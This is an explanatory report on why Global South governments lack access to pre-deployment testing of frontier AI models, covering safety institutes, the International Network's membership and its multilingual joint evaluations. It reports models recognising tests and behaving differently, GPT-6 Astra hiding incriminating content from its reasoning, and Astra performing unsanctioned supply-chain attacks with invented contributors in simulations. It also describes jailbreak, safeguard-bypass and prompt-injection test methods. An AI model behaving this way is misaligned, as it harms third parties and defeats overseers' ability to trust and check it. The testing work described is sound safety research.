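# Exclusion of Global South governments from pre-deployment testing of frontier AI models

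## What governments test before a model's release, and which governments do it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model with capabilities at or near the most advanced of its time. Companies in the United States and China build most of them. A few governments test some of these models before their public release for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Evaluation by someone outside the developer before release is usually called pre-deployment testing. Britain and the United States do most of it. Most governments of the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, a political grouping with disputed boundaries) have no part in it, and many object.

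AI safety institutes, the government bodies that evaluate advanced AI models, do this testing. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the Washington think tank CSIS, described three jobs for them: research, guidance for industry, and testing models together with the companies that make them. Britain's institute, which dates from November 2023, became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, and the American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CSIS also noted that governments had no agreed definition of a frontier model. In July 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed that definition among the things a planned American testing framework had yet to settle.

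### How a test runs

Testing depends on agreements with companies, because neither the United States nor Britain has a national law that makes a company hand over an unreleased model. CAISI uses memoranda of understanding, which record what two parties intend to do. Its first ones, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from 2024, and the Trump administration has since renegotiated them, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by its parent agency, NIST. The British institute, AISI, has similar arrangements. Those listed on its website include voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, a research memorandum with Google DeepMind and a partnership with Microsoft.

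The developer then gives testers access to a version of the model, often a snapshot from shortly before release. Some outside reviewers get no access before release, some get less than a week, and some get more than 20 working days. A test with too little time or computing power can make a model look weaker than it is. When AISI raised the usual caps on how much computation an AI agent may use, the agent's measured capability changed.

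After testing, the institute gives its findings to the developer and may publish some of them. The developer decides how to respond, and under arrangements of this kind it can release the model despite a finding it disagrees with. NIST refers to "voluntary product improvements", and the British government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes strengthening safeguards "in partnership with AI companies".

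Both governments have considered going further. In August 2026 the White House settled on a framework for testing models' hacking abilities, but Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that it too is voluntary. A week earlier, Hess had wondered whether it would be voluntary in practice. In Britain the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system that month but declined to rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). By December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, had rejected the idea.

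### How deep the access goes

"Testing access" means permission to evaluate an unreleased model, and it comes in different depths.

At the shallowest level of access, testers can only send queries, as a customer would, with all the developer's protections switched on. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report from AISI's London offices carried by The Star, describes this sort of work. Four experts ask a chatbot in various ways for instructions for making anthrax, and when it refuses they turn to a custom algorithm. Such queries show how easily an outsider could get past the protections, but they are a poor guide to what the model could do without those protections, since a refusal looks the same whether or not the model has the dangerous knowledge.

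To find out what a model can do, testers need a version with the safeguards reduced or removed. Safeguards include the model's training to refuse harmful requests and classifiers, which are separate programs that monitor the traffic and block harmful requests or actions. NIST says that developers "frequently" supply CAISI with such versions. AISI warned in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it had disabled the cyber safeguards and that its results did not reflect how the models perform in public use. Testers who also want to know what the public can get from a model have to test it with its full safeguards as well.

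A further level of access covers the model's reasoning and the developer's internal data. Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers often hide some of it from customers. Testers want to read it because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026), an evaluation company, has argued that a model capable of deception may behave well only during a test if it can tell the test from real use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether four models would sabotage safety research, but also measured how well the models could tell tests from real use. Testers can use records of the training data and of the developer's own test results to decide where to look and to check the developer's safety claims.

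Even a model's chain of thought is becoming less reliable as evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, and less likely to include anything incriminating. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

The deepest access is to the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. With the weights, testers can study what happens inside the model as it works and retrain it to see whether a safeguard survives. AISI retrained open-weight protein models, which are specialised biological tools and not frontier models in the sense used here. It found that filtering dangerous material out of the training data worked but that further training might undo the effect, which querying alone could not have shown. Access to weights is also the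 riskiest kind for a developer to give, because anyone who steals them has the model. NIST says its agreements support testing in classified environments but does not say whether any weights go there.

A government with suitable staff and computers can test open-weight models at this depth without an agreement, because anyone can download and run their parameters. But it can do so only after release, and these models' capabilities lag somewhat behind those of closed frontier models. In 2026 AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier on hacking tasks. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

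Testers need a secure environment as well as permission. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its own hacking evaluations had used their internet access to act against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened its controls on internet access, began to monitor runs in real time, and resumed most of its work around 1 October. The incident gives developers a reason to be selective about testers, but it also weakens the case for limiting access to experienced institutes, because it happened at one of the most experienced.

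### One test from start to finish

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, AISI tested whether the model would attack outsiders when it was told only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. Other AI systems had recently attacked real targets in that situation. AISI was particularly worried about supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker inserts malicious code into software that other products rely on.

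AISI described its method in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). It used Petri, a tool in which other language models simulate the whole environment, so nothing Astra did could reach a real system. AISI also had OpenAI's cyber classifiers turned off because they would have blocked the behaviour it wanted to measure.

In UK AISI simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out a full supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did, though it was given a smaller set of tests. Astra typically picked an outside software project, wrote malicious code for it and invented people to submit the code for review. Sometimes these invented people sent in harmless contributions first. AISI then took the ten scenarios most likely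 to trigger an attack and stated more plainly that anything not listed was out of bounds. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49, which suggests that much of the problem, though clearly not all, lay in how Astra read vague instructions. AISI's main caveat was that Astra may have recognised the simulation and acted differently because of it.

On release day OpenAI had described Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. It based this partly on a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. OpenAI's and AISI's results can both be right, because OpenAI tested ordinary coding work and AISI ran a hacking exercise with a layer of protection removed. But someone who had read only OpenAI's summary would not have expected AISI's numbers, which is a fair argument for having outside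 testers.

OpenAI must have had some of AISI's findings before release, because the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated the day of the launch, has sections on AISI's evaluations. AISI's 32-page report on the supply-chain tests came out on 28 September, 25 days after the model. Governments without testing access could read the report only when it became public. They could not prepare in advance or put their own questions to the model while OpenAI could still change it.

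### Which governments have done it

The governments of only two countries are publicly known to have tested unreleased frontier models for dangerous capabilities. The dates below are when their institutes announced or published the work.

| Government | Date | Tested before release | Legal basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | February 2024 | First pre-deployment tests; models not named | Voluntary agreement | AISI |
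| UK and US together | November 2024 | Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Voluntary agreements | AISI |
| UK and US together | December 2024 | OpenAI's o1 | Voluntary agreements | AISI |
| UK | November 2025 | A snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | Voluntary agreement | Souly and colleagues |
| US | By May 2026 | Some of more than 40 evaluations; models not named | Negotiated agreements with developers | NIST |
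| UK | September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Voluntary agreement | AISI |

This record has large gaps. NIST's announcement does not include a list of the models, the length of any test or an example of a developer changing a product as a result. AISI's abstract on GPT-6.2 Astra does not specify whether the testing came before or after release, so that model cannot go in the table. A government could also be testing under a confidential agreement. China's regulators have required a security assessment of public chatbots before launch under rules from 2023, but it largely covers forbidden content.

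Some rich countries are also absent from pre-deployment testing. Japan, Canada, Australia, France, South Korea and Singapore belong, with Britain and the United States, to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which was renamed in December 2025. AISI's account of the Network's July 2026 meeting, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), covers shared methods and guidance for evaluators but does not mention members testing unreleased models. Britain's agreements with its allies look similar. AISI describes its May 2026 agreement with the Australian institute as a commitment to collaborate on best practice and share research, and it describes its June statement with Germany in similarly general terms.

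### What the excluded governments lack

Complaints about exclusion often run together three things that a government might want.

One kind of access is for testing. Another is for defensive use, meaning permission to use a restricted model to find and fix weaknesses in one's own systems. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer their most capable hacking configurations only through programmes for approved users, such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing. A central bank that joined one of these programmes could patch its software sooner and would learn something about the model, but it would not be evaluating the model for anyone or advising on its release.

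The third is a say in the rules, which set what testers look for, what standard they apply, and what happens if a model fails. A government can have this say without access to models for testing. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the developers of the largest models, almost all of them American companies according to CSIS, but no public account shows the EU testing one of those models before release. Britain, by contrast, has early access to models but no legal power to make a developer act on what it finds.

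Testing an American model before release depends on agreements that developers are free to refuse and that very few governments have obtained. No standing law bars Brazil or Nigeria from such testing, but the US government can also intervene. Earlier in 2026, it stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, whether from a rich country or a poor one. Only the United States, where the companies are based, and one close ally have privileged access, so on this evidence it is hard to argue that the rich world as a bloc has shut the Global South out of testing.

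Even Britain, a US ally, is not assured of access to models before release. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) until the US government had tested them, "because they're American companies", as a senior official put it (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI, the second time in a month that it had not submitted a model to the institute (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). AISI, which Bloomberg describes as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, could do little but wait. The administration dropped the request within weeks, according to a Telegraph story picked up by Reuters (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times,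 2026).

Reynolds seems to have reached the same conclusion about Britain's leverage. When he rejected mandatory testing in December, he warned that a British law passed alone could cost the country access to models developed overseas, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). A government with a smaller market and no testing agreement probably has even less leverage than Britain.

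## Who belongs to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Kenya is the only African member, and no country in Latin America or South Asia belongs. Only Britain and the United States are publicly known to test new models before release, so membership does not imply early access. But government evaluators work out shared methods through the Network, and its members have never published rules for joining.

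### How the list came about

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The countries were the G7 members (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States) plus Australia, Singapore and South Korea. The leaders declared an "ambition to develop an international network among key partners". The statement does not define a key partner or set out how to become one. India attended the summit but was not a party to the agreement, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024).

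Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, announced the same day that the United States would help launch the network, building on the US institute's existing collaborations with Britain, Japan, Canada, Singapore and the EU. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, she said she wanted the rules for AI to be "written by societies that uphold human rights, safety, and trust". She told NPR (2024) that week that the United States was starting with "like-minded countries" but ultimately wanted as many countries as possible to take part.

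In September, Raimondo and the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, named ten "initial members" in a press release from the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024). They added Kenya, which had not signed at Seoul, and no longer listed Germany and Italy separately. The table compares the twelve governments involved, using information from CSIS and from *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a survey by the think tank Centre for Future Generations.

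| Government | Signed at Seoul | Institute or equivalent in autumn 2024 | Seat in the Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | No stated plan | Own seat |
| Britain | Yes | Institute since November 2023 | Own seat |
| Canada | Yes | Institute planned, with money pledged | Own seat |
| European Union | Yes | AI Office, which is also a regulator | Own seat |
| France | Yes | Evaluation programme run by two research bodies | Own seat |
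| Germany | Yes | No detailed plan | Through the EU only |
| Italy | Yes | No detailed plan | Through the EU only |
| Japan | Yes | Institute since early 2024 | Own seat |
| Kenya | No | No stated plan | Own seat |
| Singapore | Yes | Existing research centre that took on the role | Own seat |
| South Korea | Yes | Institute planned | Own seat |
| United States | Yes | Institute, working since early 2024 | Own seat |

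CSIS described Kenya as joining the network "instead" of Germany and Italy, which suggests that Kenya replaced them. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) noted that Germany and Italy would still take part through the EU. That does not explain why they had no seats of their own, since France is also in the EU and kept its seat. The American announcement gave no reason, but France had an evaluation programme under way and Germany and Italy had announced little, which may explain the difference.

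The United States chaired the members' first meeting, in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. NIST's fact sheet for the launch again uses the word "initial", so the hosts presumably expected more members to join.

None of these documents contains criteria for membership. Shortly before the launch, Adan and colleagues wrote that the Network had no formal procedure for deciding who was eligible, and that it was a group of separate bodies rather than a single organization. *Safer together*, an article by the think tank The Future Society, urged members to set clear criteria at the San Francisco meeting. CSIS suggested that new members should first show a minimum level of expertise and capacity. If the members have since set criteria, they have not published them.

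### What the mission statement asks for and offers

The closest thing to an entry requirement is in the opening sentence of the mission statement, where the members describe themselves as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices that facilitate AI safety and evaluation" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

This is a low bar. An office needs a mandate from its government and must "facilitate" safety and evaluation, which it could do by funding or coordinating other people's work. The phrase sets no minimum budget or staff and does not require an office to be able to test models itself. In September the Commerce Department had used a narrower phrase, "equivalent government-backed scientific office", but the word "scientific" was gone by November. Although the members call themselves "technical organisations" further down, Kenya's representative in San Francisco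 was Ambassador Philip Thigo, the country's special envoy for technology, according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*.

A great many governments would qualify if the phrase were taken literally, so it probably makes more sense as a description of the offices that had already agreed to come.

The mission statement also sets four priorities: research, testing, guidance and inclusion. Under "Inclusion", the members plan to work with rich and poor countries from every region and to give them information and technical tools "where appropriate". They hope this will help a wider range of people take part in the science of AI safety. The members decide what is appropriate to share. The commitment has no timetable and does not offer outside countries membership, a vote or access to testing.

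When the network launched, governments and foundations committed more than $11 million to research on AI-generated fakes and similar content. Of this, $3.8 million was to come through USAID, the American aid agency, for safety research and capacity building in its partner countries. None of the other listed commitments was specifically for poorer countries, and the Trump administration shut USAID down the following year.

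### The absentees

India had no institute when the Network launched. In late 2024, Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Safety Institute* said the government was expected to create one. India has since gone ahead with the institute, which its Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser describes as a central hub, incubated by the government's IndiaAI Mission, that universities and companies can join. This appears to be a government-mandated office. There is no known public record of India asking to join the Network or of the members turning it down.

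There is also no known record of an application from Brazil, which is further behind. In 2025 two Brazilian organisations, ITS Rio and the Brazilian Center for International Relations, published a design for a national institute, according to a notice circulated by the Nexa Center. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* lists Brazil among the countries where institutes are emerging, but a design is still far from a working government office. Kenya joined without an institute, so the lack of one need not have ruled Brazil out.

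China is the only absent country whose absence an American official came close to explaining. When NPR asked about it, Raimondo said "we've got work to do with China" and repeated that the United States was starting with like-minded countries. China also had no obvious counterpart to the member institutes at the time. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) found that the Chinese AI Safety Network had relatively little government involvement. China has since gained its own body, CnAISDA, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) traced to years of work by well-connected figures in Chinese AI policy.

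China was only partly excluded. When the Associated Press interviewed Raimondo for *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco*, carried by ABC News, she was still working out which other scientists might attend. The launch included scientists from governments outside the Network. By July 2026 China had its own organisation to offer, and Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) reported that Brazil was one of its 29 founding members.

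Indonesia, Nigeria and South Africa appear in neither the Seoul Statement nor the mission statement, and the Network's published documents give no reason for their absence. It is unclear whether any of them asked to join.

Several richer countries are also outside the network, including Israel, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. All Tech Is Human lists Israel among the countries with an emerging institute, and Adan and colleagues named the United Arab Emirates as a non-member whose AI development was close to the frontier.

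Nine of the Network's ten members are rich, but only six are Western in the usual sense, so "rich" describes the membership better than "rich Western states", which fits it badly. Japan, Singapore and South Korea are rich but not Western, and Kenya is neither. Counting every EU country, the Network covers 35 states, and Kenya is the only one that is clearly part of the Global South.

### Why these ten

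A lack of money and staff may be enough to explain why many small, poor countries are not members, but India and Brazil could afford an institute. Most institutes had budgets of around $10 million a year in 2024, and the established ones had 20 to 30 staff, according to CSIS. Britain's had about $65 million. The organisers also did not require members to have a working institute, since they admitted Kenya and Australia before either had said whether it would set one up.

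Alliance with the United States explains the membership better. Raimondo spoke of "our allies and like-minded partners" when she announced the members, which easily explains China's absence. It explains the absence of India and Brazil much less well, because both are democracies. If being like-minded means believing in democracy, as Raimondo suggested on NPR, far more than ten candidates qualified.

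India's institute came too late for the launch, which helps explain why India was not among the first members. Timing cannot explain why the list was still the same in July 2026, twenty months later, when India had an institute and the launch members were supposedly only the initial ones.

The remaining explanation is that the host chose the members. The United States announced the Network, named its members, and hosted and chaired the first meeting. Kenya's seat is hard to explain any other way, since Kenya had neither signed at Seoul nor announced an institute. The policy journal InterMEDIA attributes much of Kenya's standing to its diplomacy. Thigo already sat on the UN secretary-general's advisory body on AI, as one of only six Africans among its 39 members, so Kenya had a known official whose job was to attend such meetings. This explanation is an inference, as no public document says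 why the United States picked Kenya.

The organisers probably started with the G7 and a few close partners, added one African country with an active envoy, and then stopped. Nobody seems to have designed a rule to keep the Global South out. But having no membership rules may be a bigger obstacle for a government that wants to join than a rule excluding it would be, because the government cannot show that it qualifies and has no decision to appeal.

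### What a seat confers

The Network's first joint exercise shows that membership does not amount to pre-deployment access. In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes, with input from other members, tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta had already released. They used public benchmarks covering school mathematics, reading comprehension and performance in fourteen languages. The members conceded that the mathematics and reading benchmarks were probably saturated, meaning that leading models already scored too well to be distinguished by their results. Any government with enough computing power could have run the same tests without special permission.

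The teams ran the exercise to practise working together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that Singapore first scored the model at 89.9% on the mathematics test, against 94.8% for Britain and 96.4% for the United States. After comparing code and transcripts, the teams traced the gap to different limits on answer length and different ways of extracting the final answer. Singapore's corrected figure was 96.2%.

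On reading comprehension, the American score was 82.7, more than nine points above the British one. The American team had let the model reason step by step and had spent longer refining its instructions. If three well-resourced institutes can get such different results on an easy test of a public model, a score alone is of little use to governments that have to rely on someone else's testing and cannot see how it was done.

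Institutes arranged access to models for testing separately from the network. The American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 under their own agreements with the company. Singaporean bodies had worked with Anthropic on red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) across languages and cultures, but *Safer together* does not describe this work as testing before release.

Adan and colleagues recommended that companies not yet give the whole Network access to unreleased models. They recognized that doing so would allow more institutes to test, let companies deal with them all at once, and make practices more consistent. But they thought the information was too sensitive to share even among the members, some of which had weaker cybersecurity than Britain and the United States. Companies would probably want to keep choosing which institutes they dealt with, especially since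 one member, the EU, can regulate them. The Network also cannot put pressure on companies, whereas the American and British governments can do so with firms located in their countries.

Later events support their last point, at least on the American side. In September 2026, while Britain was coordinating the Network, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute. Britain's role as coordinator did not visibly protect it.

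Members of the Network meet regularly, compare methods, write guidance together, and may share results from their own evaluations "as appropriate". The Network does not set binding standards, but helping to write its guidance gives members a modest say in the rules. CSIS argued in 2024 that American officials should want to take part because the EU might draw on the Network's work when writing codes of practice for AI developers. The same reasoning applies to Brazil and India, which are not members.

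It is unclear how much Kenya benefits from its membership. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) listed the members represented at a meeting in Vancouver that year, and Kenya was the only one of the ten not on the list.

### The Network without "safety"

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, described the change as part of a wider trend. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names. Britain became Network Coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the role as helping to shape rigorous approaches to measuring AI. It mentions no power to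 admit members and no plan to seek new ones.

The American account of the Network's purpose had changed more than the name. In February 2026, NIST said in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI takes part to advance practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It also promised that CAISI would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions, including those at that month's AI summit in India, which was not a member. The Biden administration also had national aims for the Network, and Raimondo was open about who she thought should write the rules. But the administration also spoke of wanting as many countries as possible to take part, an aim that NIST's announcement does not mention.

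In July 2026 the members met again in Seoul, and AISI listed the same ten. They also completed their first best-practice document, on automated evaluation of language models, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote it for third-party evaluators and expects governments outside the Network to need such evaluators too. It is probably the most useful thing the group has given outsiders so far. It explains how to choose a benchmark, keep scores comparable, get a model's best performance, and find errors in the test itself. The three institutes had run into much the same problems in 2024.

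The document, however, covers only existing tests, and mostly those that measure how well a model performs a task. The members left out red-teaming, tests of AI agents, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous, and the interpretation of results. AISI's supply-chain tests of GPT-6 Astra fall outside the document's scope for at least two reasons, since they tested an agent and examined its inclinations.

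Some of what the document omits is public elsewhere, and it points readers to several guides. Other material will probably stay private. In a paper published alongside the meeting, the Canadian institute argued for as much transparency as possible, except for sensitive details such as test questions on biological weapons or hacking and methods for getting past a model's safeguards. The exception is reasonable because anyone could misuse the material and developers could train their models on the questions. But it also means that a government learning to test from the Network's publications will learn least about the dangers that pre-deployment testing is mainly meant to catch.

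## What the Network's joint tests in many languages found

One argument for admitting more governments is that they would improve the tests, because a tester in Nairobi or Hyderabad notices things that a tester in London does not. The Network's members produced some evidence on this in two joint exercises in several languages, which they ran after their 2024 pilot. Kenya took part in both. Native speakers caught errors that automated scoring had missed, but it is less clear that a government needed to be involved to catch them.

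### The multilingual exercise

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the first exercise, which the members presented in Paris in February 2025. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also contributed. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. Both had come out in 2024, so this was not pre-deployment testing. For the same reason, the scores are now better evidence about how to test than about how safe current models are.

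The English test set had 699 prompts. Of these, 251 were jailbreaking attempts, which try to make a model ignore its instructions, 148 concerned privacy, and 100 each concerned intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The institutes translated the prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, producing more than 6,000 new translations. For some languages, they translated only part of the set. They combined human and machine translation and had native speakers check the results.

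Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. A third language model, the automated judge, classified each answer as acceptable (safe and relevant) or not, and as a refusal or not. Reviewers at the institutes then read the answers in the languages they knew, and where they disagreed with the judge, their verdict counted.

On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The teams did not reveal which model was which. Both models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, but their scores in every language were within roughly 10 to 15% of their English scores. They were weakest against jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half the attempts acceptably. On privacy, though, the best of the other languages scored about 8 points higher than English on one model and 14 points higher on the other.

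| Language | Reviewed by | Judge and reviewers disagreed | What the reviewers reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Japan | 18.9% | Jailbreaks worked 63.7% of the time on one model, against 26.3% in English |
| Telugu | Canada | 15.0% | One model replied in English more than 75% of the time |
| Mandarin | Australia | 10.6% | The two models handled 65% and 67% of jailbreaks acceptably |
| Farsi | Canada | 8.9% | 21 of 496 answers were unacceptable in Farsi but acceptable in English |
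| French | France | 8.3% | About level with English overall, but 8 to 10 points worse on jailbreaking |
| Korean | South Korea | 6.7% | 98 jailbreaks worked only in Korean, 29 only in English |
| Cantonese | Canada | 5% or less | Unacceptable answers were no more common than in English |
| Kiswahili | Kenya | 5% or less | The two models differed by up to 31 points |
| Malay | Singapore | 5% or less | Safeguards were weaker than in English, and some answers drifted into Indonesian |

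The judge did worst in Japanese, which is spoken in a rich country and has plenty of text to train on, and fairly well in Kiswahili. These results count against the idea that automated scoring fails mainly in the languages of poor countries. Some of the disagreement between the judge and the reviewers was about how to label answers. The French reviewers and the judge agreed 97% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable, but differed more often on whether it counted as a refusal.

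But the Japanese results show that the problem was real. Of 800 answers to the questions about crime, privacy and intellectual property, the reviewers found 111 unacceptable, and the software judge had passed 59 of those. It never failed an answer that the reviewers found acceptable. An institute that relied on the judge alone would have missed more than half of the unacceptable answers. The true gap may have been wider, because the reviewers could see the judge's verdicts as they worked.

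### What the native speakers caught

The judge's most common mistake was to accept an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful advice. It made this mistake in English too, and a better judge could probably catch many of these answers. Catching other errors required someone who knew the language or the place.

In Farsi, a model declined to reveal defence secrets but then recommended sending such information through messaging apps popular with Farsi speakers, such as Telegram, and the judge passed the answer. Kenya's reviewers found that the judge had recorded a reply beginning "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as not being a refusal. The Malay translation of a prompt had turned "forge" into a neutral word for "copy", which made the question more innocent than the English one.

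Canada's Telugu reviewer noticed that many answers counted as harmless only because they had nothing to do with the question. A model that handles a language poorly can therefore get a good safety score in it, and the score may fall as the model improves.

Native speakers were also an imperfect standard. Farsi and Telugu had one reviewer each. South Korea's four reviewers often disagreed, and one of the four sometimes changed a verdict on a second reading. The teams also based the results on a single run in each language.

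### The exercise on AI agents

In the next exercise, published in July 2025, the members tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It covered nine languages, adding Hindi and dropping Cantonese and Malay.

Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, describe 156 tasks per language, which the teams translated from English. In some, the user asked for something plainly harmful. In others, the request was innocent, but a file or website contained a malicious instruction, or a careless agent could send private data to the wrong person. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, including some on phishing and impersonation. The teams tested two unnamed models, a large closed one and a smaller open-weight one, and used two other models as judges.

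The larger model behaved acceptably in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one in 14% to 35%. Scores were slightly higher in English overall, but only because of the larger model, and no language was consistently safer than the rest. These figures are rough, because a two-point difference amounts to about three tasks and translation errors in the code broke some of the tools. The agents also failed many of the harmless tasks (about 30% in English), which lowered their scores, so a low score does not always mean dangerous behaviour.

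The judges did worse than in the first exercise, although the two exercises are not strictly comparable. One judge disagreed with human reviewers 15% to 36% of the time, and the other 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, which supports the case for wider participation much better than the earlier results did. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) points out that two of those languages are Indian, yet no Indian institution took part.

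### Safeguards outside English

Other recent work supports these findings, though much of it is about how little testing there is. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cites studies from 2024 and 2026 in which safeguards weakened outside English, particularly in languages with little training data. Developers rarely do safety training in languages other than English, and most multilingual safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) cites a Microsoft Research survey which found that some languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark.

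Safeguards are probably weaker outside English in general, but the size of the gap depends on the model and the type of harm, and the privacy results show that it can disappear or reverse. The Frontier Model Forum says it is also unclear whether the model itself gets worse or the separate classifiers around it fail. Finding out requires tests with the classifiers switched off, so a government that can only query the public product could discover that safeguards fail in Hindi but would struggle to determine why.

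At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, developers voluntarily committed to evaluating their models in more languages. If they keep that commitment, they will need many reviewers.

### Whether it takes a government

The two exercises make a good case for native-speaking reviewers, but they support including more governments only if governments are the best way to find those reviewers. The members' own practice suggests they are not. Canada's institute covered Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu, none of which is an official language of Canada. Australia reviewed Mandarin, and *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from its Department of Industry, Science and Resources, credits researchers from the national science agency, a university and outside organisations such as Gradient Institute and Mileva Security Labs.

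Outside the joint tests, Singapore brought together more than 350 people from nine Asian countries to look for stereotypes in models' answers in regional languages. Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project worked with Indian community health workers on a set of tests called Samiksha. Masakhane, an African research community, assembled a benchmark of 64 African languages, far more than any government has contributed to the Network. Much of this expertise is available for hire.

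Testers can speak a language without knowing the place where it is used. Canada's team wrote its Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong but judged the answers by the law and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help with copyright infringement, but it involved T. S. Eliot, whose work is out of copyright in Canada. Similarly, a reviewer in Ottawa may speak perfect Telugu without knowing how a fraudster in Hyderabad would approach a victim. A contractor in Hyderabad would know, so this is an argument for hiring locally rather than for giving India a seat.

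A contractor's client decides what to test and whether to publish the results, and a client who has never heard of a local type of fraud will not commission a test for it. Bhatia and colleagues argue for evaluation that is independent of AI companies, partly because companies can otherwise select their own evaluators. A government can set its own agenda and keep a team together after a project's money runs out. But it is not neutral, and a ministry that helps define harmful content may want that definition to include criticism of itself.

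Kenya's experience suggests that membership in the Network does not bring much control either. Its staff wrote tasks and analysed results, but Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in either exercise. Singapore ran Kenya's fraud tasks on its own platform, supplied the annotation guides and led the analysis. No public document gives Kenya the right to run the tests again. There is no record of Canada running models either, so poverty does not fully explain Kenya's role, and both countries may have chosen their roles. Still, a good contractor could have done most of what Kenya did. A government would differ from a contractor if it had the power to decide what counts as a failure, and the joint exercises gave Kenya little of that power.

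### Hacking and biological weapons

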